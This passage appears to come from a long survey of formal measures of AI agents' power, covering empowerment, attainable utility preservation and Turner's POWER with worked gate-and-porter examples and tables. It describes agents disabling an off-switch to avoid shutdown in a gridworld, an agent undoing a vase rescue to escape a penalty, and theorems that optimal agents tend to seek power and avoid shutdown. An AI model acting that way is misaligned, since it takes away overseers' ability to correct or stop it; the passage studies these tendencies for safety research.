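| Responds to requests | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Attentive, adjusts to each goal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
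| Attentive, behaviour fixed as for a traveller who wants it open | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first two travellers are equally well placed. But in an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend on the state and the action, not on the reward. A researcher who observes the attentive porter with a traveller who wants to get in, and then swaps in other goals, will therefore get the result in the last row. A gate that opened nine times in ten for no reason would also score 0.5, so the calculation doesn't distinguish this traveller's power from luck in Barry's sense. A researcher can fix this by letting the porter's policy depend on the traveller's goal, which requires a model of what the porter knows about that goal.

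The gap is smaller in practice than this example suggests. Most people whose wishes others anticipate could also give orders, and a measure based on actions would count the orders they could give. The measure fails completely only where orders would have no effect. Abizadeh restricts the idea to intentional agents with preferences, so it is unclear how far it extends to AI systems. But employees can adapt their work to what they expect an AI system to favour before it has produced any output, and a log of the system's actions would not show that.

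### One number or a place for the second agent

If power-over is a kind of power-to, a measure of power-to can include it, as long as the outcomes include what other people do. Suppose one AI system can set two switches independently, and another can set one switch and make a porter open or close a gate. If the outcomes include only the switches, the first system can bring about four combinations and the second only two, so the system that controls a person looks weaker. If the outcomes also include what the porter does, both systems can bring about four.

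The second count is fairer, but a researcher still can't tell from the total which system controls a person. That would require a separate calculation of how far each system can determine what the porter does. Even then, the figure would be the same whether or not the porter was glad to help.

Researchers also cannot always find an agent's total power by adding up its power over each person. Morriss imagines a buyer with enough money for B's car or C's car but not both. The buyer has each power separately but cannot use them together, so it is unclear how much power he has over B. Baumann and Cramer are sceptical of overall totals because they doubt that there is a non-arbitrary way to weigh an agent's different powers against each other.

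If power-over is a separate relation, a measure of it has to take two agents, A and B, whereas a measure of power-to takes only one. B needs its own actions and goals, so the model has to be a Markov game. Because Baumann and Cramer require inequality, the measure must also be calculated both from A to B and from B to A.

Someone who accepts Lukes's argument still has to do most of this work. Whether an outcome was imposed on B or welcome to him depends on facts about B, such as what he wanted and what would have happened to him if he had refused. The model has to include those facts whether or not power-over is a kind of power-to. The remaining dispute is whether to report the result as part of A's total or on its own. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* makes this depend on the task. It adopts Allen's division of power into three interrelated facets, power-over, power-to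 and power-with. It uses the first to explain how some groups dominate others and the second to explain how the people they dominate still manage to resist. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system dominates its users would need a separate figure for power-over, because a large total could come entirely from switches.

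## Empowerment: how far an agent's actions determine what it observes

The idea of empowerment dates from 2005, when three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, published *Empowerment*. They asked what could guide an animal that cannot simply learn by trial and error because a single mistake may kill it. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and money in a person's bank account all bring more options. They measured these options by how much information an agent's actions can carry to its own later observations. Counting the available actions isn't enough, because many actions may have the same result and one action may have several.

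### Bits, noise and channels

Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication lines, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A draw from eight equally likely cards has three, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the card. When the outcomes have unequal probabilities p, the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An event that happens nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since an observer can usually guess right.

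*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later observation S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

The gate opens nine times in ten if the traveller asks and never if he doesn't. If he asks half the time, it opens in 45% of cases, and whether it opens has an entropy of 0.9928 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.4690 bits for someone who knows that he asked and zero for someone who knows that he didn't, so it averages 0.2345 bits. The traveller's action therefore provides 0.9928 − 0.2345 = 0.7583 bits of information about what he sees.

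This figure depends on his habits. If he always asks, his action carries nothing, because anyone who knows his habit learns nothing new from hearing him ask. *Channel capacity* removes the dependence. It is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the action could produce. At this gate the best mixture is to ask about 46% of the time, slightly less than half because asking is the option with the uncertain result. The capacity is then

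C = log₂(1 + 0.9 × 0.1^(1/9)) ≈ 0.763 bits

### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's next n actions to what it observes after them:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S after n steps), starting from state s

The maximum is over every way of choosing the n actions, including at random. If each sequence of actions leads to one certain result and the agent can reach k distinguishable results, it achieves the maximum, log₂ k bits, by making all k equally likely. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same observation has an empowerment of log₂ 1, or zero bits.

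In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 for one step and log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, for five. A fixed box on the grid blocks some routes, so an agent next to it has slightly less empowerment, down to 5.86 bits. But if the agent can push the box, being near it raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up.

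That increase disappears if the agent cannot see the box. Klyubin and his colleagues deliberately counted only what the agent perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. This ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly. Counting only perceived effects suits a theory of how an animal should choose its actions, but it suits a theory of power less well. If the AI system that diverts a town's water could not observe the dry taps, they would not count toward its empowerment. Many later researchers replace the agent's observations with the full state of the world, which solves this problem if the model of the world includes the taps.

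### An ability the agent need not use

Empowerment avoids the exercise fallacy because it is defined as a maximum. At the same gate, a traveller who never asks and one who always asks both have a mutual information of zero but an empowerment of 0.76 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani write in their survey *Empowerment* (2013) that the calculation assumes actions are chosen freely, unconstrained by any existing strategy. Empowerment therefore also meets Braham and Holler's requirement that a measure of power leave out the agent's preferences.

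The person calculating empowerment still has to decide which actions to include. If developers have trained a model never to write a threatening email, its empowerment depends on whether that person counts writing one as a possible action, and the formula does not determine whether the model is unwilling or unable to write it.

Empowerment also avoids the vehicle fallacy, since its formula contains no resources. Money raises empowerment only if it changes what the agent can bring about. Empowerment does not give credit for luck either, because the actions in the formula are interventions. The modeller sets them and then looks at what follows, so the man who claps for the sunrise scores zero.

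Empowerment is specific to a state, so it is closer to Morriss's ableness than to his ability. But it also depends on the horizon. If an AI model on a disconnected computer could persuade someone to plug in a network cable within n steps, its n-step empowerment would already include what it could then do to a distant server.

Salge and colleagues describe a measure closer to ability, which averages empowerment over possible states, weighted by how likely each state is. This average assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Suppose that one gate opens only if the traveller speaks, another opens only if he keeps quiet, and he is equally likely to be at either. He has one bit of empowerment if he knows which gate he is at, but none if he doesn't, because speaking and silence then each open the gate half the time.

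Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish *potential* empowerment, the maximum defined above, from *effective* empowerment, the mutual information that a particular policy achieves. They compare potential empowerment to a hiker standing on a peak with many trails to choose from, and effective empowerment to the hiker going down them. Most large-scale work has used the effective kind because it is much easier to compute. Even in a small maze, an agent with five actions has nearly ten million possible ten-step sequences. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), for example, uses "empowerment" to mean the effective kind throughout. Reading this as a measure of what an agent *could* do risks repeating the exercise fallacy, because a capable agent with an unvaried policy will score low.

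### Scores for the gates

The lock, the willing porter and the porter who fears dismissal all give the traveller the same probabilities of what he will observe after each action, so his empowerment is the same in all three cases.

| Gate | Opens if the agent asks | Opens if the agent does not ask | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.9 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Willing porter | 0.9 | 0 | 0.76 |
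| Porter who fears dismissal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Contrary porter | 0 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Gate that often opens anyway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Gate that ignores requests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gate that never opens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contrary porter opens only when nobody asks him to. He gives the traveller as much control as the others do, provided the traveller knows to keep quiet. At the gate that often opens anyway, the traveller's empowerment is only a fifth as large as at the lock, because asking makes less difference. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) counts this in favour of empowerment, because it measures an agent's control over the outcome rather than its luck, and doesn't require anyone to guess which goals the agent is likely to have.

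The formula uses only the probabilities that the gate opens, so the reason it opens, in this case the threat to the porter's job, cannot affect the result.

### Choosing a horizon

The researcher chooses the number of steps, n, and this choice can change which states have high empowerment. With n = 1, an agent in a cell just large enough to take one step in any direction has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. Longer horizons separate the two, but a very long one can erase other differences. Once an agent has time to reach every state from every other, all states have the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings who can do anything from anywhere have no reason to prefer one place to another. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) found that empowerment was almost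 uniform across their small grid world by 32 steps.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object that any choice of n is arbitrary, and that letting n grow without limit doesn't always solve the problem. They give a case in which empowerment keeps switching between two values depending on whether n is odd or even. The same happens to a guard who starts in a hall and must move at every step, first to either of two side rooms and then back to the hall. He can be in either room after an odd number of steps, which gives him one bit of empowerment, but only in the hall after an even number, which gives him zero. His empowerment therefore never settles on one value as n grows.

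Schneider and colleagues' answer is *discounted empowerment*, which adds up the values for all horizons and gives less weight to the longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. The guard then gets a single stable score. Ji and colleagues instead observe the agent at a random moment, with a fixed chance of stopping at each step. They also let the agent react to events along the way instead of committing to n actions in advance. Someone still has to choose λ or the chance of stopping, so these methods make the choice of horizon less abrupt without removing it.

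### Equal scores, unequal control

Turner and colleagues' other example is more damaging. In it, two states have equal empowerment at *every* horizon, although one clearly allows more control over the future.

A simplified version has two travellers, who each go through a left or a right gate and then stay permanently in a left or a right room. For the first traveller, each gate leads only to the room on its own side. The second can enter either room from either gate. Each traveller can be at either of two gates after one step and in either of two rooms after two or more, so both have exactly one bit of empowerment at every horizon. But if there is a coin at the left gate and a bed in the right room, only the second traveller can have both.

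Discounting cannot fix this, because if two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, any weighted sum over those horizons is equal too. Stopping at a random moment does not help in this version either, because a single snapshot shows a gate or a room but never the combination.

Observing the whole route does help. The restricted traveller has two possible routes, which gives one bit, and the other has four, which gives two bits. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar repair, although they think their own measure, POWER, is better suited to Markov decision processes. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted in 2005 that the whole sequence of observations could replace the final one. The example therefore counts against the usual version of empowerment but not against the general idea.

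If we measure whole routes, the guard's score would grow without limit just because he keeps walking between the hall and the side rooms, since the number of different routes he can take grows with time. Turner and colleagues suggest considering only stationary policies, under which he makes the same choice every time he is in the hall. He then has only two possible routes, and his score stays at one bit however long he walks. But this restriction also excludes some things he can do, such as visiting the left room today and the right room tomorrow.

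### Differences nobody cares about

The formula for empowerment counts the distinguishable results an agent can produce, regardless of how much they matter to the agent or to anyone else. A decorator who can choose among sixteen wallpapers has four bits of empowerment, while a judge who can only convict or acquit has one bit.

Klyubin and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it made the measure universal. They mention an agent in total darkness that can produce a flash and see it with its own eyes. Evolution driven by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. This disregard for usefulness is harder to accept in a measure of power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that empowerment has no clear interpretation as a capability to attain goals, and that a robot maximising a person's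 empowerment would offer as many options as possible, even if the person could not cope with them. Oberman similarly objects that a fall of two bits does not measure what someone can still achieve by their own standards.

A defender can reply that options are useful when nobody knows what they will be for. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even with no bottle to open. Ji and colleagues have proved a version of this for a world with a finite number of states. If the possible goals are spread evenly in all directions, an agent's potential empowerment guarantees it a minimum ability to adapt to a goal it learns about later.

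The theorem's weak point is its condition about goals, because people's goals are not spread evenly. People care a great deal about food, shelter and staying out of prison, and very little about most of the differences a sensor can detect. Ji and colleagues also show that when some kinds of goal are more likely than others, a highly empowered state may give no ability to adapt, and that in continuous worlds even unlimited empowerment may give almost none. The theorem therefore supports empowerment as a rough guide to preparedness, but not as a measure of how well placed a person is to live the life they want.

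One remedy is to limit which observations count. If a researcher records only whether a defendant goes free, the wallpaper cannot affect the result. This works, but the researcher must then judge what matters, which the measure was meant to avoid. That judgement is also hidden in the description of the sensor.

### The porter as part of the world

Empowerment therefore measures a rather thin kind of power-to. It records what an agent could bring about, whether or not it ever does so and whether or not the outcome matters to anyone. Other people can affect the result, but only in the way that locks and walls do. The original model has three variables: the agent's sensor, its actuator and everything else, which Klyubin and colleagues call "the rest of the system" and which includes both the porter and the gate.

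For power-over, this means that an agent's empowerment can be the same whether it moves a box or a person. An agent that can push the box on the grid has up to 7.79 bits of empowerment. If a man stood in the box's place and moved one cell in whichever direction the agent walked into him, the agent's empowerment would be exactly the same, whether he moved because he was afraid of being hit or because he was enjoying a game.

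A researcher could also calculate the man's own empowerment. Salge and colleagues report that when agents share a world, their scores depend on each other, and in some cases one agent can raise its score only by lowering another's. But a wall could cause a low score for the man just as easily as the agent could. To measure the agent's power over him, a researcher would have to use the channel from the agent's actions to the man's actions, instead of to the agent's observations. Even then, the number of bits would not reflect the blow he expects if he stands still.

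## Attainable utility and POWER: how well an agent could pursue many goals

Empowerment is higher for a choice of sixteen wallpapers than for a verdict because its formula contains no goals. *Attainable utility* is the value an agent could reach for a given goal by pursuing it as well as possible from its present state, whether or not the agent has that goal. For example, a traveller can keep asking at a gate that opens nine times in ten. His attainable utility for getting inside is about 0.99, even if he would rather stay out and never asks.

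An agent in a given state has a separate attainable utility for each possible goal. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is a training method that penalises an agent for changing its attainable utilities for a chosen set of goals. POWER is a measure that averages attainable utility over many goals.

### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

Designers often give an AI system a goal that leaves out something they care about. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function is wrong. The designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. AUP relies on the fact that such damage hinders many goals at once, as a broken machine hinders every goal that needs it. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of other goals will therefore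 probably stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it, even if nobody has written that goal down.

The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each action, the agent works out how far its attainable utilities would differ from what they would be if it did nothing:

PENALTY = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ(action) is the value the agent could reach for auxiliary goal i by taking the action and then pursuing that goal. The agent trains on its ordinary reward R minus a share of the penalty:

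R_AUP = R − λ × PENALTY / SCALE

SCALE is the sum of the values Qᵢ(doing nothing), and the designers choose λ according to how cautious they want the agent to be.

Turner and his co-authors tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of square cells. In one of them, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal cell, and the direct route pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 if the agent does nothing. One requires the crate and falls to 0 after the push. The other depends on where the agent is standing and falls to 9. PENALTY is then 10 + 1 = 11 and SCALE is 20, so with λ at 0.67 the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 11/20, or about 0.37. Reaching the goal cell ends the episode, after which the agent cannot pursue any auxiliary goal. PENALTY then equals SCALE, and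 the agent earns only 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The direct route therefore totals about −0.04, which is worse than standing still. A route that leaves the crate movable incurs only small penalties for walking before it reaches the goal, so its total can still be positive. When λ is above 1, the penalty for ending the episode exceeds the reward of 1, which is why agents with those settings never finished the task.

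AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues argue that this is needed, even for gains at the goal the robot ought to have, because its designers must remain able to correct it. In another gridworld, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. An agent with no penalty disables the switch and goes on to the goal cell. An agent penalised only for losses does the same, because staying on makes it better able to pursue all the auxiliary goals. Full AUP penalises this improvement as a large change, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The experimenters counted that as the best outcome, although the agent fails its task.

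This works only if the comparison covers enough future steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. An agent that never shuts down then has an expected discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. But an agent that does nothing for one step could still disable the switch at the next, so the penalty for disabling it is only 1 when the comparison covers a single step. Full AUP uses a model of the world to predict the result of doing nothing for several steps. By then the inactive agent is off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 250.

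AUP penalizes an agent for losing abilities as well as for gaining them. It would penalize a robot for taking a master key, but also for handing back a key it already had.

### Crates, vases and green cells

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, with at most 20 steps per episode and 30 random auxiliary goals. Besides the crate and off-switch gridworlds, one had a person pacing up and down whom the agent could bump into, and another had a vase that the agent earned a reward for rescuing from a conveyor belt. The last had a pallet on its way to a person, and the agent was supposed to leave the pallet alone. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each gridworld.

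| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP that penalises only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP that compares with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP that compares with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

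Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. It fails in the vase example because it compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, in which case the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken. The agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact, so it rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Full AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing from that step on, which removes the reason to undo the rescue.

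Turner and colleagues also found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. They took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

These worlds had only dozens of states. When *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tasks, AUP still needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and a careless step can set off changes that spread for a long time. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones, but the reward ignored green cells. The researchers measured side effects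 by how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have formed without the agent.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn about random goals defined state by state, so the experimenters used a single auxiliary goal instead. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number, which had no intended meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then in most tasks trained with the penalty for 3.9 million more. The experimenters compared it with an agent trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard training algorithm.

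| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a simpler penalty, on any change to the starting layout, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. But when yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The AUP agent's behavior also depended on its settings, and with a large enough λ it stopped moving.

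The results show that a penalty based on a meaningless goal can protect things the designers care about, at least in worlds where damage is hard to undo. They are weaker evidence about power, because the agents were simple and SafeLife contained no one they could have power over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents, replacing attainable utilities with scores from overseers such as smaller models.

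### POWER as an average over goals

AUP tracks changes in ability, so it gives no figure for how much power an agent has. Turner and colleagues defined POWER to provide one, based on what they call the dispositional view of power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s it is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the attainable utility for one goal, R(s) is that goal's reward for being in state s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. For example, a reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which becomes 1 when multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ.

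In the simplest case, the agent can move in one step to any of k outcomes and then stays there for good. Suppose that the reward for each outcome is an independent random number, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Whatever the numbers turn out to be, the best policy goes to the outcome with the highest one, so POWER is the average size of the largest of k random numbers. The largest is below x only if all k are, which has probability xᵏ. The average is the area under the chance that the largest exceeds x:

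POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

One outcome gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3 and nine give 9/10. Adding a second outcome raises POWER by 0.17, but adding a tenth raises it by less than 0.01, because an agent with nine outcomes to choose from usually has a good one already. Empowerment also grows more slowly as the number of outcomes increases, but unlike POWER, it has no upper limit.

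POWER handles the cases that were problems for empowerment. The guard who must keep walking between a hall and one of two side rooms has a single stable score, about 0.58 if he is patient, because he spends half his time in the better room and half in the hall. POWER also distinguishes the two travellers who had equal empowerment at every horizon. With a discount factor of 0.5, the one who can combine either gate with either room scores 0.67, and the one whose gate determines his room scores 0.62. The gap closes as the discount factor approaches 1, since a very patient traveller cares only about the room he ends up in.

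But POWER can exaggerate what an agent is able to do, because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but Turner and colleagues think this doesn't give you the power to win with high probability. They suggest calculating POWER from the policies an agent knows how to find. Suppose that one room has two outcomes that are easy to reach, and another has one easy outcome and two that each require a single correct action out of an astronomical number. Ordinary POWER is 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. For an agent that will never discover the two special actions, the second room offers only one outcome, so the revised calculation gives 1/2. The revised measure is more realistic, but it requires someone to find out what the agent knows, which is much harder than describing the rooms.

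### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it can settle in a left or a right room. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Shutting down is best in two of them and staying on is best in four. The count is the same for any three different rewards, including rewards that designers chose so that the agent would shut down.

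Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open to it in another, the state with more futures has at least as much POWER under at least half of the ways of shuffling rewards among states. Similarly, when an agent chooses between two branches that each lead to places it can reach in no other way, entering the branch with more futures is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled rewards as entering the other. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, most ways of shuffling the rewards make it optimal to avoid any one state that it can never leave, provided there are enough other places to stay. Models often represent shutdown as a state of this kind. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best in the long run not to die immediately, even though most of them are very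 different from the game's own score.

The theorems do not imply that the best policy always goes where POWER is highest. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two-thirds of goals, because the state with the higher POWER is a detour for most goals.

The proofs apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe fully, and real AI systems rarely meet these conditions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the requirement of optimality and showed that similar tendencies appear in many decision procedures that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their settings. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to trained agents under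 certain assumptions. If an agent never reached the shutdown state in training, its training rewards fit both a goal that favours shutdown and one that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit.

### How much the spread of goals contributes

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that counting shuffled rewards reveals little about the agents people will build. He calls the problem "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about designers, but people worried about AI want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. His example is a person deciding whether to help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour harming her, but this doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to do so. Adding more crimes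 to the list would increase the number of shuffles that favour harm without making the person any more dangerous.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the point by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to go there. If they really would, designers have an easy way to make an agent harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and this applies to the original argument about shutdown too.

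The small example shows how much POWER depends on the way states are described. If shutdown is split into ten states that differ only in their labels, and the two rooms are kept, one of the shutdown states is the best outcome in ten cases out of twelve. An agent that can choose among the ten shutdown states has a POWER of 10/11, while an agent that can choose between the rooms has a POWER of 2/3. A defender of POWER can avoid this by giving the ten states the same reward, since nobody cares which of them occurs. But that is a judgement about which goals are likely, and the theorems are general because they avoid such judgements.

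Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They write that some of the shuffled rewards may be more likely than others and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. So Thorstad's objection applies mainly to using the theorems as a forecast. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also concludes that the theorems give limited support for such a forecast, because of what they assume about goals and situations.

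Thorstad's comparison with a decent person also has a gap, because it assumes that training gives AI systems decent values about as reliably as upbringing gives them to people. He supports this partly with the moral understanding that language models show. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system can give the right answer about a hypothetical case and still act differently in a real one. The argument about trained agents shows that good behaviour in training can leave a system's goals in new situations undetermined, but it does not show how likely each of the remaining goals is. That depends on how training works, so neither counting shuffles nor comparing AI systems with decent people can settle it.

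### POWER at the gates

At the lock, the agent can ask once, and it ends up inside for good with probability 0.9 if it asks. Call the rewards for the two outcomes *in* and *out*, and let each be a random number between 0 and 1 as before. If *out* is higher, the agent keeps quiet and gets *out*. If *in* is higher, it asks and gains nine-tenths of the difference on average. So

POWER = average of *out* + 0.9 × average of max(*in* − *out*, 0) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.65

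The 1/6 is the average of the larger of two random numbers minus the average of a single one, 2/3 − 1/2. The willing porter and the porter who fears dismissal respond with the same probabilities as the lock, so POWER is 0.65 for all three gates. An agent with no choice has a POWER of 0.5.

The agent gets that 0.5 without doing anything, which Barry would call luck. It stays the same at every gate only because the random goals favour neither side. If the traveller is certain to want to get in, with a reward of 1 for the inside and 0 for the outside, his entire score can come from luck.

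| Gate | Opens if asked | Opens if not asked | POWER with random goals | POWER if the traveller only wants to get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, willing porter or porter who fears dismissal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Gate that often opens anyway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| Gate that ignores requests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gate that never opens | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With random goals, POWER at these gates is always 0.5 plus a sixth of the difference asking makes, so subtracting 0.5 gives something close to Barry's decisiveness. When the goals favour one outcome, a traveller at a gate that ignores him scores as highly as one whose request decides the outcome. Subtracting what he would get by doing nothing, separately for each goal, corrects this and gives 0.9 at the lock and 0 at the gate that ignores requests.

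AUP already makes that kind of comparison, but it also treats the lock and the two porters alike. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 1 for ending up inside and another gives 1 for ending up outside. Asking raises the attainable utility of getting in from 0 to 0.9 and lowers that of staying out from 1 to 0.1, so PENALTY is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. It is the same whether the agent works a lock, accepts a favour or relies on a threat.

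### People as help or hindrance

Like empowerment, both methods avoid the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy, because they assess what an agent could attain rather than what it does or owns. They therefore measure power-to, and POWER comes closer than empowerment to the everyday idea of being well placed to get what one might want. The drawback is that someone has to specify the goals.

Neither method treats other people as agents. In the gridworld with the pacing person, bumping into the person removes them from the world, and AUP agents learn to go around them for the same reason they learn not to wedge the crate in a corner. Their random goals assign rewards to whole arrangements of the grid, and both actions put some arrangements out of reach, including every arrangement with a person in it if the person is removed. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues write that they neither assume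 nor model another agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) responds to this limitation by having agents also take account of the future welfare and agency of others, with a setting for how much others count relative to the agent itself.

POWER also does not measure what happens to other people as an agent gains more of it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Thorstad compares POWER with three senses of human disempowerment distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales: being under an AI system's illegitimate power, losing the ability to build a flourishing life, and losing influence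 over the decisions that shape civilisation. The theorems do not establish any of these, since an agent can put itself in a better position to save whales without controlling anyone.

Neither method measures what the porter would lose by refusing, either. A detailed enough model could include his dismissal as a state of the world, and some of the random goals would then assign it a high reward and others a low one. His job would be treated like the position of the crate, as something the agent might or might not want to change. If he lost it and an equally obedient porter replaced him, the traveller's chances at the gate would not change.

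## What is lost when other people are treated as part of the environment

Empowerment and POWER give the traveller the same score whether the obstacle is a porter who fears dismissal or a lock. The scores match because researchers turn a situation with several people into a model with one agent, and this leaves out the porter's fear.

### How the porter disappears

In the Markov game of the gate, the traveller either asks or keeps quiet. The porter hears whether the traveller asked, and either pulls the bolt or leaves it alone. A researcher who wants to model only the traveller takes three steps.

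1. Fix the porter's policy. Suppose he pulls the bolt nine times in ten after a request and never otherwise.
2. Average over what he might do. If pulling the bolt always opens the gate, a request gets the traveller in with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and silence gets him in with probability 0.
3. Keep those two probabilities and drop the porter's actions, policy and rewards.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the general rule:

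T(next state | state, my action) = Σ P(others' actions | state) × T(next state | state, my action, others' actions)

The sum runs over everything the others might do. The best policy in the reduced model is the agent's best response to the others, so the model is adequate for advising the traveller. Researchers use the method routinely. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes training game-playing agents by absorbing the opponents' behaviour into the environment and then solving the one-agent problem that remains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions that an agent can treat the others as a source of noise.

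The averaging merges different causes. If a porter always pulls the bolt but it sticks one time in ten, the traveller also gets in with probability 0.9, and nobody can tell from the 0.9 how much was the porter's doing. His rewards don't enter the sum. They explain his policy, but a researcher who already knows the policy no longer needs them.

### Why the three gates must score the same

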